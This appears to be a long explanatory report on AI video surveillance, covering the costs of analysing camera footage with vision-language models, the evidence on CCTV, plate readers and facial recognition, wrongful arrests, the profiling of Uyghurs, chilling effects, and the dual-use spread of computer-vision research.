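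Patel prices the analysis in tokens, the units that AI models process and vendors charge for. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens make about 75 words, according to OpenAI figures cited by the investment firm BOND. A vision-language model divides an image into small patches and converts them into tokens, so a larger or more detailed image usually costs more to analyse. Patel assumes 1,000 tokens per frame, about as many as in a 750-word article.

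He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so each camera supplies 3,153,600 frames:

100,000,000 cameras × 3,153,600 frames × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. It comes to $315 per camera per year, or 3.6 cents an hour. An FBI agent paid $50 an hour to watch a single camera would cost about 1,400 times as much. A fairer comparison is with a security guard who watches many screens at once. If the guard earned $25 an hour and watched 20 screens, each camera would cost $1.25 an hour, still about 35 times as much as the model.

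Patel gives no source for the number of cameras, but it falls within the range that current US sales imply. His price is also realistic. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash already cost $0.10 per million input tokens in February 2025, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

### How the answer changes with the inputs

If the model analyses one frame every ten seconds, a person walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres between frames and could pass a shop door without appearing in any of them. Analysing a frame every second would catch most passers-by but cost ten times as much, about $315 billion. The guard with 20 screens would then cost only about three and a half times as much as the model, below Bankston and Soltani's tenfold threshold.

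Operators can save most of that money by skipping frames in which nothing moves. Software detects movement by comparing each frame with the one before, which takes very little computing power. If 5% of frames contained movement, Patel's bill would fall from $31.5 billion to about $1.6 billion. The 5% is an assumption, and the real share would be lower in a locked storeroom at night and much higher at a busy junction.

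A conventional detector, trained to recognise a fixed list of objects, can also save money. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) puts its running cost at about $0.00004 per image at high volume, against $0.00025 for a vision-language model from Google's Gemini Flash series. The detector was more accurate on everyday objects (91.2% against 68.5%), but it found none of the objects outside its training list, while the Gemini model found about half. An agency could therefore run a detector on every frame and send only the frames with people in them to the more expensive model.

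| Scenario | Analysis cost per year |
|---|---|
| Patel's inputs | $31.5 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |
| Only the 5% of frames with movement | $1.6 billion |
| One frame a second, only the 5% with movement | $15.8 billion |
| Al-Hamadani's price per image for Gemini | $79 billion |
| A trained detector instead of a vision-language model | $12.6 billion |
| 10,000 cameras, with Patel's other inputs | $3.2 million |

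Hong Kong has roughly 10,000 police cameras, and at Patel's rates its government could have a model describe the footage from all of them for $3.2 million a year. An investigator can spend even less by analysing footage only when a case requires it. One day of video from 1,000 cameras would cost $864 to process and take a person 24,000 hours to watch.

### How fast prices are falling

Patel also assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year. The national bill would then be about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and he thinks that by 2030 it might be less than the cost of remodelling the White House.

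Roodman and Bye (2026), in the Epoch AI paper *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found an even faster fall: the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. It fell about 75-fold a year when a score had just become possible, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate is the better guide for cameras, because models have been able to describe an ordinary street scene for some time.

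Economists who study prices per token report much smaller falls. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that the price of a given level of quality fell by 71% a year on a large online marketplace for AI models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. It finds no fall in the last seven months of that period. Zhu's data cover only text and code.

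The table applies each rate to Patel's $31.5 billion, starting in March 2026.

| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | $2.4 billion | $187 million | $1.1 million |
| Tenfold | Patel | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, after two years | $6.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $65 million |
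| 71% | Zhang and colleagues | $9.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $223 million |
| 40% | Zhu | $18.9 billion | $11.4 billion | $4.1 billion |

These rates differ partly because Epoch AI measures the cost of answering a question, which falls when a newer model reaches the answer with less written reasoning. Describing a camera frame takes little reasoning, and the agency has to pay for the image tokens anyway, so the price per token is closer to what Patel is estimating. But Zhu's 40% is an average across the market, and an agency with 100 million cameras would look for the cheapest model that could do the job. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among reasonably capable models, which fell by 37% to 57% a year depending on how capable they had to be, so tenfold looks too optimistic for this task.

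Zhang and colleagues find that vendors rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so buyers usually have to switch to a new one to save money. A police force that switches has to test its system again, because different models can give different answers to the same question about the same footage.

Even so, cost is not a safeguard against mass surveillance. At the slowest rate in the table, analysing every camera in the country would cost about $4 billion in 2030, and a single city can already afford to analyse its own cameras.

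### What the estimate leaves out

Patel's estimate covers only the cost of analysing images. It treats all 100 million cameras as if the government already had access to them, but most belong to businesses and households, and the state has to seek access to the footage, as *Surveillance Deputies* (2023) describes for doorbell cameras. The state would have to persuade the owners or obtain legal orders, and then connect thousands of incompatible systems. Falling token prices will not solve these problems, which could easily be harder than paying for the analysis.

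Transmission and storage also cost money. If each frame takes up 100 kilobytes, the agency keeps it for 30 days, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, storing frames from every camera would cost about $620 million a year. Keeping continuous video at a modest one megabit per second would raise that to nearly $8 billion. An agency could transmit less by analysing video on local machines, as some Chinese agencies do, but it would have to buy them.

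The $0.10 covers only the model's input, and vendors usually charge more for output. If output tokens cost four times as much and the model wrote a 50-token note on each frame, the bill would rise by a fifth, or $6.3 billion. Most of those notes would describe uneventful scenes, such as an empty car park, so a sensible operator would request a note only when something changed.

Errors are a larger expense. The best of the four small models that Cavasin and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 0.07% of frames from ordinary scenes. At that rate, asking one question about every frame in Patel's scheme would produce about 600 million false flags a day. If reviewers took five seconds to dismiss each one, about 105,000 of them would have to work eight hours every day, more people than the Stasi's full-time staff. At $50 an hour, they would cost about $15 billion a year. A better model would cut this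 cost sharply.

Some errors get past the reviewers. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) recounts how police in Arkansas held a couple with a baby at gunpoint after a plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen. In another case involving Flock's plate readers, the driver received a $35,000 settlement, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. That sum would pay for a year of Patel's analysis on about 110 cameras.

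Finally, a government needs people to act on what it learns, and this limits mass enforcement far more than selective repression. Officers still have to make arrests, and courts can hear only so many cases, so a state that wanted to punish every offence its cameras recorded would soon run out of staff. It could still find and harass a few thousand opponents, because software could search everybody and officers would visit only the people it had chosen. Barak gives a similar example in which the leaders of an automated tax agency order investigations of their political enemies.

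### Why many harmless sightings add up

A single sighting in a public place usually reveals little about a person. A neighbour may see a woman leave home at eight, and a shopkeeper may see her buy lunch. But someone with every sighting of her from a year can work out where she works, which friends she has stopped visiting and which clinic she attends on Thursdays. Lawyers and privacy scholars call this aggregation, because combining the sightings reveals facts that none of them shows alone.

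The effect does not require many cameras. A commentary from the Cato Institute (2026) imagines a government camera pointed at one man's house. Its operators could log the parcels on his porch and when he comes and goes, walks his dog and sends his children to school. Together, these details would be useful to a burglar, even though a passer-by could see any one of them.

Aggregation can also identify people whose faces no camera captured. Suppose that 1,000 residents of a city of one million use a certain bus stop at eight in the morning, and 1,000 enter a certain office building at nine. If the two habits were unrelated, only one resident on average would have both (1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But neighbours often work in the same places, so singling someone out might take a third or fourth location. An analyst can then use the route and a list of the building's employees to find the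 person's name.

Investigators have always been able to build such records of people's movements, but they needed something like Bankston and Soltani's team of five for each person. Video analytics produces these records for everyone at once, as text that a computer can sort. Phone companies also hold detailed location records, but cameras capture people who left their phones at home and show who was walking beside them.

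Rules that judge each intrusion separately handle aggregation badly. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that the law ignores small losses of privacy from doorbell cameras, glasses and watches because each is trivial, and that people then get used to being watched. Judging the whole record would address this, but it requires someone to decide how many sightings are too many. Alito accepted short periods of tracking but objected to 28 days of it, without saying exactly when the police had gone too far.

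## Evidence of benefits and harms

Most research on cameras and crime concerns ordinary CCTV from before software could search footage for a face. Much less research covers AI-analysed networks, and a good part of it comes from police forces and vendors. The evidence of harm is also uneven. Wrongful arrests caused by false matches are well documented, but claims about the effect of surveillance on a whole society rest mainly on studies of internet users and on data from China.

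### Crime under ordinary CCTV

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 studies from 1977 to 2017. Each study counted crimes before and after cameras were installed, in the area with cameras and in a comparison area without them. The comparison area shows roughly what would have happened without the cameras. If crime fell from 100 offences to 80 near the cameras and from 100 to 92 in the comparison area, the estimated effect of the cameras would be a 13% fall, because 80 is 13% less than 92.

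The average across all 76 studies was also a 13% fall, but results varied widely by place and type of crime. The table uses figures from the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*. "No clear change" means the average was too close to zero to rule out chance.

| Setting or type of crime | Studies | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% fall |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% fall |
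| Town and city centres | 33 | No clear change |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% fall |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% fall |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% fall |
| Violent crime | 29 | No clear change |
| Disorder | 6 | No clear change |

Cameras did not usually push crime into neighbouring areas. Of the 50 studies that also looked at those areas, six found that crime had moved there and 15 found that it had fallen there too, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*.

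Crime fell by 15% where staff watched the cameras live and could respond, and did not clearly fall where nobody did. Software can watch every camera all the time, so video analytics might also reduce crime. But the reduction may have come from the guards and officers whom the staff sent out, and software does not supply those. None of the reviews tested why cameras work. France's trial of crowd-monitoring software around the 2024 Olympics did not establish whether the software reduces crime, since its evaluators mainly examined how well it detected events.

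Schemes that combined cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing, cut crime by 34%, while cameras alone or with one other measure had no clear effect. Some of that reduction must therefore be due to the other measures.

Other reviews also find that cameras can reduce crime, but they differ on where. A 2017 review by Alexandrie used only seven studies, all randomised or natural experiments, which are better at separating cause from coincidence. It found that crime fell by 24% to 28% on public streets and in urban subway stations, but found no reduction in parking facilities, where the 2019 review by Piza and colleagues found the largest effect. A 2020 follow-up by the same team found the largest reductions in schemes run by security personnel.

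### Plate readers and car theft

*Automated License Plate Readers, Vehicle Theft, and Clearance* (Mourtgos and Adams, 2026), a working paper, is the most relevant study of fixed plate readers. Mourtgos and Adams write in City Journal that the readers are associated with an 11% reduction in motor vehicle thefts. They used national FBI crime data and records from Flock Safety of where it had deployed its cameras. The company says that it did not fund the research or influence the results.

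The main weakness of any such study is that towns choose when to buy plate readers. A town may buy them just after thefts have peaked, or set up a car-theft squad in the same month. Researchers can adjust for the trends they can measure, but they may not know about the squad. Mourtgos and Adams say they cannot answer definitively whether plate readers improve safety enough to justify the expense and the loss of privacy.

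Random assignment avoids this problem, and researchers have tried it twice, both times with plate readers mounted on patrol cars. In the first trial, *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent these patrols to 15 of 30 crime hot spots in two neighbouring jurisdictions and found no detectable effect on car theft.

The second trial took place in Mesa, Arizona, where a squad used plate readers on some routes and checked plates by hand on others. Taylor, Koper and Woods (2011), in *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona*, report that the readers checked eight to ten times as many plates, produced nearly three times as many hits on stolen vehicles and doubled the number of vehicles recovered. But calls to the police about car theft fell only where officers had checked plates by hand, not where they had used the readers. Carr, in *Estimating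 the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*, suggests that residents may have noticed the officers who were checking by hand. Calls about drugs fell for several weeks in the areas with readers.

The Mesa results show why a system should not be judged by its hits, since a tool can recover twice as many stolen cars without deterring anyone from stealing them. They are weaker evidence about permanent networks, because each hot spot received only eight hours of patrols over the whole study, whereas a fixed reader works day and night.

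The one large study of face recognition and crime, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It compares changes in cities that adopted the technology with changes in cities that had not yet done so, and links adoption to lower rates of felony violence and homicide. It finds no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. The reductions were larger in cities that adopted early, which is a reason for caution, because those cities had by far the worst software and one would expect them to benefit least. They may have differed in other ways that reduced violence, such as having better-funded detectives.

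### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran live facial recognition from fixed cameras for the first time, at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. Officers switched the cameras on for 24 operations and arrested 173 people, according to the Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the system produced one false alert. The force also reports that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same six months a year earlier, and that violence against women and girls was down 21%.

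The arrests are the stronger part of this evidence. One woman had been at large for more than 20 years after missing a court date for an assault in 2004, so it seems unlikely that ordinary police work was about to find her. Other suspects might have been found soon anyway. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) also reports that, of 249 arrests that followed live recognition in Croydon from the start of 2024, including two years of visits by camera vans, 193 had led to a charge or caution. The published figures do not show how many officers each operation needed, or how many arrests the same officers would have made without the cameras.

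The fall in crime is much harder to interpret, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of several other changes in Croydon. In August 2025, before the pilot began, the Met said that shoplifting reports there had already fallen by nearly a third in six months and that it was putting more officers on the streets, according to Inside Croydon's *Police rule out using Live Facial Recognition on Surrey Street* (2025). Police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot. Places selected after an unusually bad period tend to improve whatever anyone does, because part of the bad period was chance.

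Recorded offences also fell across London, by 3% in the year to March 2026, according to the Greater London Authority. Croydon did about 8% better than the city on that measure. However, neighbourhood crime, a narrower category that includes street theft, robbery and vehicle crime, fell by 14% across London in the year to June 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London, after Met boosts local policing*. If most of Croydon's offences were of these kinds, the area may have done no better than the rest of London.

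One flaw could instead make the comparison understate the technology's effect relative to having no face recognition at all. Vans had visited Croydon throughout the previous two years, so the pilot's baseline already included some live recognition.

At one every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests also imply that the cameras were on for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months. So few hours could have a large effect if the arrests removed prolific offenders, or if people with warrants began avoiding the high street. Either explanation would need good evidence, especially for violence against women and girls, much of which happens indoors.

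The Met could have run a better test by comparing Croydon with the other 19 London town centres that received extra patrols in the summer of 2025. This would have controlled for the patrols and the London-wide trend. Assigning the fixed cameras at random would also have avoided the bias from choosing a hotspot. The force promised an evaluation in January 2026. In November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) still quoted the unadjusted year-on-year figures.

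### Norwich and the yield of a scan

On 21 November 2026, police in Norwich, a city in eastern England, scanned more than 7,000 passers-by and found nobody on their watchlist, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026). In March, they had used two vans to scan more than 50,000 faces in three and a half hours. Rimmer's *50,000 faces scanned in facial recognition technology trial in Norwich* (2026) reports that the March scan matched two men. One had failed to appear in court. The other was under a court order as a sex offender, but officers let him go because he was complying with it.

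The table lists these results alongside Croydon's and those of two other operations nearby, described in *Facial recognition van leads to two arrests in Ipswich*. The Essex figures cover two years and come from Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests or wanted people found | Faces per person found |
|---|---|---|---|
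| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Ipswich, February 2025 | 47,000 | 5 | 9,400 |
| Ipswich, later deployment | 27,531 | 2 | 13,800 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |
| Norwich, March 2026 | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Norwich, November 2026 | 7,000 | 0 | – |

The lack of matches in Norwich is unsurprising given its own record. At the March rate of two matches per 50,000 faces, a crowd of 7,000 would produce at least one match in only about one deployment in four. At Croydon's rate, the same crowd would have led to two or three arrests. The difference could come from the watchlist, the location or the threshold, and their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

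A day without matches makes Croydon a weaker guide to what other towns should expect, though it does not make live recognition useless. If a force has to scan 20 times as many innocent faces for each wanted person, it is much harder to argue that the search is proportionate, even though the software and the intrusion on each passer-by are the same.

Counting matches can also make a deployment look better than it was. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office. The software may have identified all 86 correctly, but 79 of the stops did not lead to an arrest for a breach. Some people will consider those stops a useful check and others an unjustified burden on people who were obeying the rules, and accuracy figures cannot settle that disagreement.

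### Wrongful arrests after false matches

By March 2026, police in the United States had arrested the wrong person after a face recognition error in at least nine documented cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of those arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man whose hood hid part of his face. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

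In each of these cases, the software gave police a bad lead and police failed to check it. Anyone who compared Woodruff with the footage would have seen the problem. Better algorithms would prevent some of these arrests, but so would a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone.

The nine known cases are not enough to calculate an error rate. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, and about a tenth of American police departments use the technology, so the known cases are probably a tiny share of all the arrests it has led to. Nine is also a minimum, because a suspect may never learn that a search took place, and someone who is released after a day has little reason to sue. A proper estimate would require police to record every search and its outcome.

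In November 2026, inspectors reported that some investigators in British police forces did not know that a match from a retrospective facial recognition search was only a lead, and that others made too few checks before acting on one. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in The Guardian, adds that this led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Officers also searched with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces.

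The Met says nobody has been arrested because of a false alert from live facial recognition. This is plausible, partly because an officer responding to a live alert is standing in front of the person and can compare faces and ask for identification. After a retrospective search, officers may arrive at a suspect's home weeks later, when the person can no longer easily prove where they were. Live alerts still cause harm on a smaller scale. Police wrongly stopped Shaun Thompson outside a London station in February 2024, and he went to the High Court over it.

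Face recognition in shops can cause similar harm without an arrest. Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in areas where most residents were not white. False matches led staff to confront customers, throw some out and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

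Detroit police changed their practice after three misidentifications and the lawsuits that followed. A 2024 settlement tightened the rules, and police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, though the count does not measure how many crimes went unsolved as a result.

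Errors harmed all of these people. An accurate system can do at least as much damage, for example when an officer looks up a former partner's car in plate-reader records or a state uses it to find members of a minority.

### Police searches for Uyghurs

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in western China. In *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans* (2019), Paul Mozur of the New York Times used procurement documents to show that police elsewhere in China wanted cameras that could recognise people as Uyghur. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018. One tender, from Shaanxi province, was for a camera system that could distinguish Uyghur from non-Uyghur faces. This is biometric categorisation, which does not require a watchlist or people's names.

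A tender is good evidence of what the police wanted, because they had no reason to invent a requirement that suppliers would have to meet. It does not prove that a supplier delivered the system or that it was accurate. Mozur had evidence that police used such software in one city, Sanmenxia, where it ran 500,000 checks in a month on whether residents were Uyghurs.

In Xinjiang, cameras were one of many sources of police data. In 2018, Human Rights Watch used procurement notices to describe a police platform that combined footage, some of it from cameras with face recognition, with records from checkpoints, phones and home visits. The platform flagged people for investigation, and officials sent some of them to detention camps. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

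No one can say how many people would have escaped detention without the cameras, because informers, checkpoints and phone searches could have identified many Uyghurs without face recognition. The better-supported conclusion is that the police set out to find people by ethnicity and vendors offered a tool for it. A more accurate tool would have made the harm worse.

### Unrest and face recognition in China

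In the economics paper *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) tried to measure how police face recognition affects protest. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government procurement contracts, then matched the two by prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings.

Their first finding is that local police bought more face recognition in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest. This correlation alone is weak evidence that unrest led to the purchases, because a growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. The researchers therefore also used the weather, since people are less likely to protest in heavy rain and rain has no obvious direct connection with police software budgets. Purchases also rose after unrest that favourable weather had helped to produce,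 which suggests that officials were responding to the protests themselves.

It was harder to establish whether the purchases reduced protest. Police who expect trouble buy more cameras, so a simple comparison could make cameras appear to cause protest. The researchers instead compared the effect of good protest weather across prefectures. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more face recognition, and the researchers concluded that the technology suppresses protest.

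This is the best quantitative evidence that AI-analysed cameras can weaken political opposition, but it is indirect. A prefecture that bought cameras may also have hired informers or trained riot police at the same time. The reports of unrest came from a database of news coverage, so tighter censorship in the same places could make protest appear to fall. The data also cannot separate people who stayed at home out of fear, which is the usual meaning of a chilling effect, from people the police had already arrested.

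### Chilling effects on people who are not suspects

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful behaviour because they think someone may be watching. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, by the legal scholar Jon Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, summarises the argument of Penney's book on the subject. Penney argues that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority produce the effect, and that they add up, so people censor themselves most when all four are present. He also argues that people become more conformist, which goes beyond avoiding illegal acts.

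Face recognition could combine all four. Schneier and Penney give the example of Lao Duan, a Chinese man who could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's cameras recognised him at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message calling him untrustworthy.

Schneier and Penney worry mainly that surveillance could prevent social change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use were once illegal and widely seen as immoral. Some people went ahead anyway, and others came to see that no harm followed. Public opinion shifted first and the law later. Schneier and Penney argue that this shift could not have happened if surveillance had caught or frightened off the early experimenters.

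British history gives some reason to doubt Schneier and Penney's argument. Britain went from around 100 CCTV systems in 1990 to more than four million less than two decades later, according to estimates cited by Piza and colleagues. During the same period, it introduced civil partnerships for same-sex couples. However, those cameras did not identify people, and Schneier and Penney's argument is about systems that do so and act on what they find. No democracy has yet operated such systems on that scale.

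The research behind Penney's account is mostly about the internet. His best-known study, *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's first disclosures appeared. Views dropped immediately and then kept falling. Although the study was observational and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, the timing fits a chilling effect and the study measured what people did.

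For a 2017 paper, Penney also asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to various kinds of monitoring. Most said that government surveillance would make them less likely to write about certain topics online. People are often wrong about how they would behave, so this is weaker evidence than the Wikipedia data.

In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen subset of her 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then showed everyone a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes. Among participants who considered surveillance justified, the reminder made those who thought they held a minority opinion less willing to express it. This is some evidence against the view that surveillance doesn't affect people with nothing to hide. However, she measured only what people said they would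 post, on one subject and in one sitting.

None of these three studies involved a camera, so their results may not apply to camera networks. Readers can easily skip a Wikipedia article, but avoiding every street camera would mean staying at home, so people may change their behaviour less in public places. However, attending a demonstration is much riskier than reading about one, so surveillance may deter protesters more.

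Evidence on whether cameras keep people away from public places and events is thin and mixed. An English review summarised by the College of Policing found that CCTV did not seem to encourage or discourage people from using an area, but the cameras had no face recognition and the activity was shopping, which is not sensitive. A 2019 survey of about 1,100 Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, asked about live face recognition. More than a third of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police were using it, but this is a stated intention rather than observed behaviour. *AI-tocracy* measured actual protests, but in a country where protesters can expect punishment.

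A better test would be fairly simple to design. Police could announce live recognition at some randomly chosen events and not at others, while researchers counted attendance and asked people nearby why they had stayed away. Until someone does this, related evidence makes it reasonable to expect that cameras have chilling effects in democracies, but the size of those effects is unknown.

### People who feel safer under cameras

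Many people, however, say facial recognition would make them feel safer. *Met Police arrests more than 170 people using facial recognition cameras* (Bunn, 2026) quotes polling in which over half of Britons said they would feel safer if police put face recognition vans on their local high street. In the 2019 London survey, about half of respondents said police use of the technology would make them feel safer, while more than a third worried about their privacy. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the head of the Met puts support for the technology higher still, at around 80% of Londoners.

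These answers deserve some weight. Fear of crime keeps people at home, as fear of surveillance might, and a woman who feels able to walk to the station at night has gained some freedom. Anyone who accepts stated intentions as evidence of a chilling effect must also accept stated feelings as evidence of reassurance.

But both kinds of answer are predictions about how people would feel. Londoners' sense of safety has barely changed as police use of live facial recognition has grown. In late 2025, 68% felt safe walking alone in their area after dark, compared with 69% a year earlier, according to the Greater London Authority. This is a crude check on the predictions, because the police use the cameras in only a few places and many residents will never have seen one.

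Polls also combine the answers of people with very different reasons to trust the operator. In April 2025, 74% of Londoners said they could trust the Met, but the figures were lower among Black and LGBT+ respondents. A majority can feel safer while the people most likely to be wrongly stopped feel less safe. Someone may also support using a camera van to find wanted rapists and still object to a permanent record of who visits a mosque, so a question about "facial recognition" in general doesn't show much about which uses people would accept.

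## Dual use and why the technology spreads

A technology is dual use when the same components serve both accepted and harmful purposes. Export law often uses the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses, but that sense leaves out the police forces and shops that operate most camera networks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the broader sense, noting that an algorithm that tags friends in social media photos could also help a government repress its citizens.

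Some technologies have only one serious use. An anti-personnel mine exists to injure people, so a country that bans it gives up little that civilians value. General-purpose technologies such as electricity are at the other extreme, because they spread through most of the economy and make other inventions possible. Hardly anyone would ration electricity just because secret police also use it. The components of video analytics fall at different points between these extremes. A vision-language model is both dual use and general-purpose, since the same model can search street footage and read invoices.

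### The same parts in different systems

| Component | Accepted use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Showing staff that a fire exit is blocked | Recording who enters a clinic |
| Person detector | Alerting staff when someone climbs a bridge railing | Flagging every gathering of more than three people |
| Face vector | Unlocking a phone | Naming everyone at a demonstration |
| Tracking model | Measuring how long passengers queue | Following a journalist to a source's home |
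| Vision-language model | Describing a street to a blind pedestrian | Finding everyone who carried a protest placard |

*The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, a survey of British professionals, describes "virtual fences", lines that an operator draws across a camera's view, for example along a bridge railing. When someone crosses the line, the software alerts staff or plays a warning message. The same kind of fence around a parliament building would detect the first demonstrators to arrive.

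Amnesty International (2026) reports that it has documented abuses linked to face recognition in the occupied Palestinian territories, Hyderabad, New York City and Argentina. It calls the technology "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". The objection has to be to particular systems, such as those that identify strangers in public, rather than to the mathematics, because a phone that checks its owner's face computes the same kind of vector. Taken literally, Amnesty's statement would put face recognition close to land mines, as a technology that is unacceptable in any use.

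A few components come close to having a single purpose. Chinese police, for example, asked suppliers for cameras that could tell Uyghur faces from others, which required a classifier whose only evident use was to single out a minority. A law could ban that classifier with almost no harm to anybody else. Preventing someone from building another would be much harder, because a developer needs only an ordinary face model and a set of labelled photographs.

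### From research papers to surveillance patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tried to measure how much academic computer-vision research ends up in surveillance. Nature published the final version in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. The team collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the field's most influential conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

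Six researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, mostly about bodies or body parts such as faces. Only 1% of each dealt exclusively with things other than people, and the rest did not specify. None of the 200 documents guaranteed that the data would stay under the control of the person it described.

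The team could not read all 23,000 patents that closely, so it searched them for 57 words and phrases and counted any patent containing at least one as a surveillance patent. In the 1990s, half of the papers cited by any patent were cited by at least one surveillance patent. By the 2010s, the share was 79%. The number of such papers rose from about 330 to about 1,840, which is the fivefold increase in the press release.

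Most of that increase comes from the growth of the field. Patents cited 664 of the papers from the 1990s and 2,327 of those from the 2010s, so even if the share had stayed at half, the number would have grown about 3.5-fold.

The word list is the study's main weakness. It includes "surveillance" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "man", "street" and "purchase". A patent for a robot gripper could mention a hand. Kalluri and colleagues checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and they dropped unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. But ten patents is a small sample, because a word that misleads one time in five would still pass all ten checks about 11% of the time, and a patent is counted if it contains just one of the 57 words.

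The team's counting method also raises the share. A paper counts if any patent citing it contains a listed word, and roughly half of all the patents do (more than 11,000 out of more than 23,000). If three patents picked at random cited a paper, the chance that at least one contained a listed word would be about 86%. Kalluri and colleagues find that a majority of patented papers feed into surveillance in most countries, institutions and subfields, but their method would have produced much the same result without any special tie to surveillance.

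Some errors also lead to undercounting. The citation data missed about a fifth of the links between papers and patents, and a word search can overlook some documents because they refer to people as "objects". One paper on classifying objects mentioned people only in the small print of a figure, where the classes included "person sitting".

The close reading of 200 documents is stronger evidence, but it measures something broader than what most people mean by surveillance. A car that brakes for pedestrians, for example, extracts data about human bodies. A patent also shows only that somebody claimed an invention, not that anyone built it or that the police bought it. The study is good evidence that most of this research is about people, and therefore that road safety and mass surveillance draw on the same papers. It is much weaker evidence that the research mainly serves mass surveillance.

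Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, studied the 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three leading conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched company websites, the web and existing databases for military or surveillance work. They found documented ties for 44% of the sponsors, or about 206, and about 30% of those did not disclose the ties publicly. A conglomerate with one defence contract counts as much as an arms maker, so the 44% figure does not measure how much research serves military or surveillance customers. But it suggests that researchers who publish a better person detector should expect some of their readers to work on surveillance or weapons.

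Garcia and Katirai also give an example that is hard to classify. Military organisations fund computer vision for clearing land mines. Communities badly need the mines cleared, but armies could reuse the results in their own operations.

### Keeping face recognition out of a system

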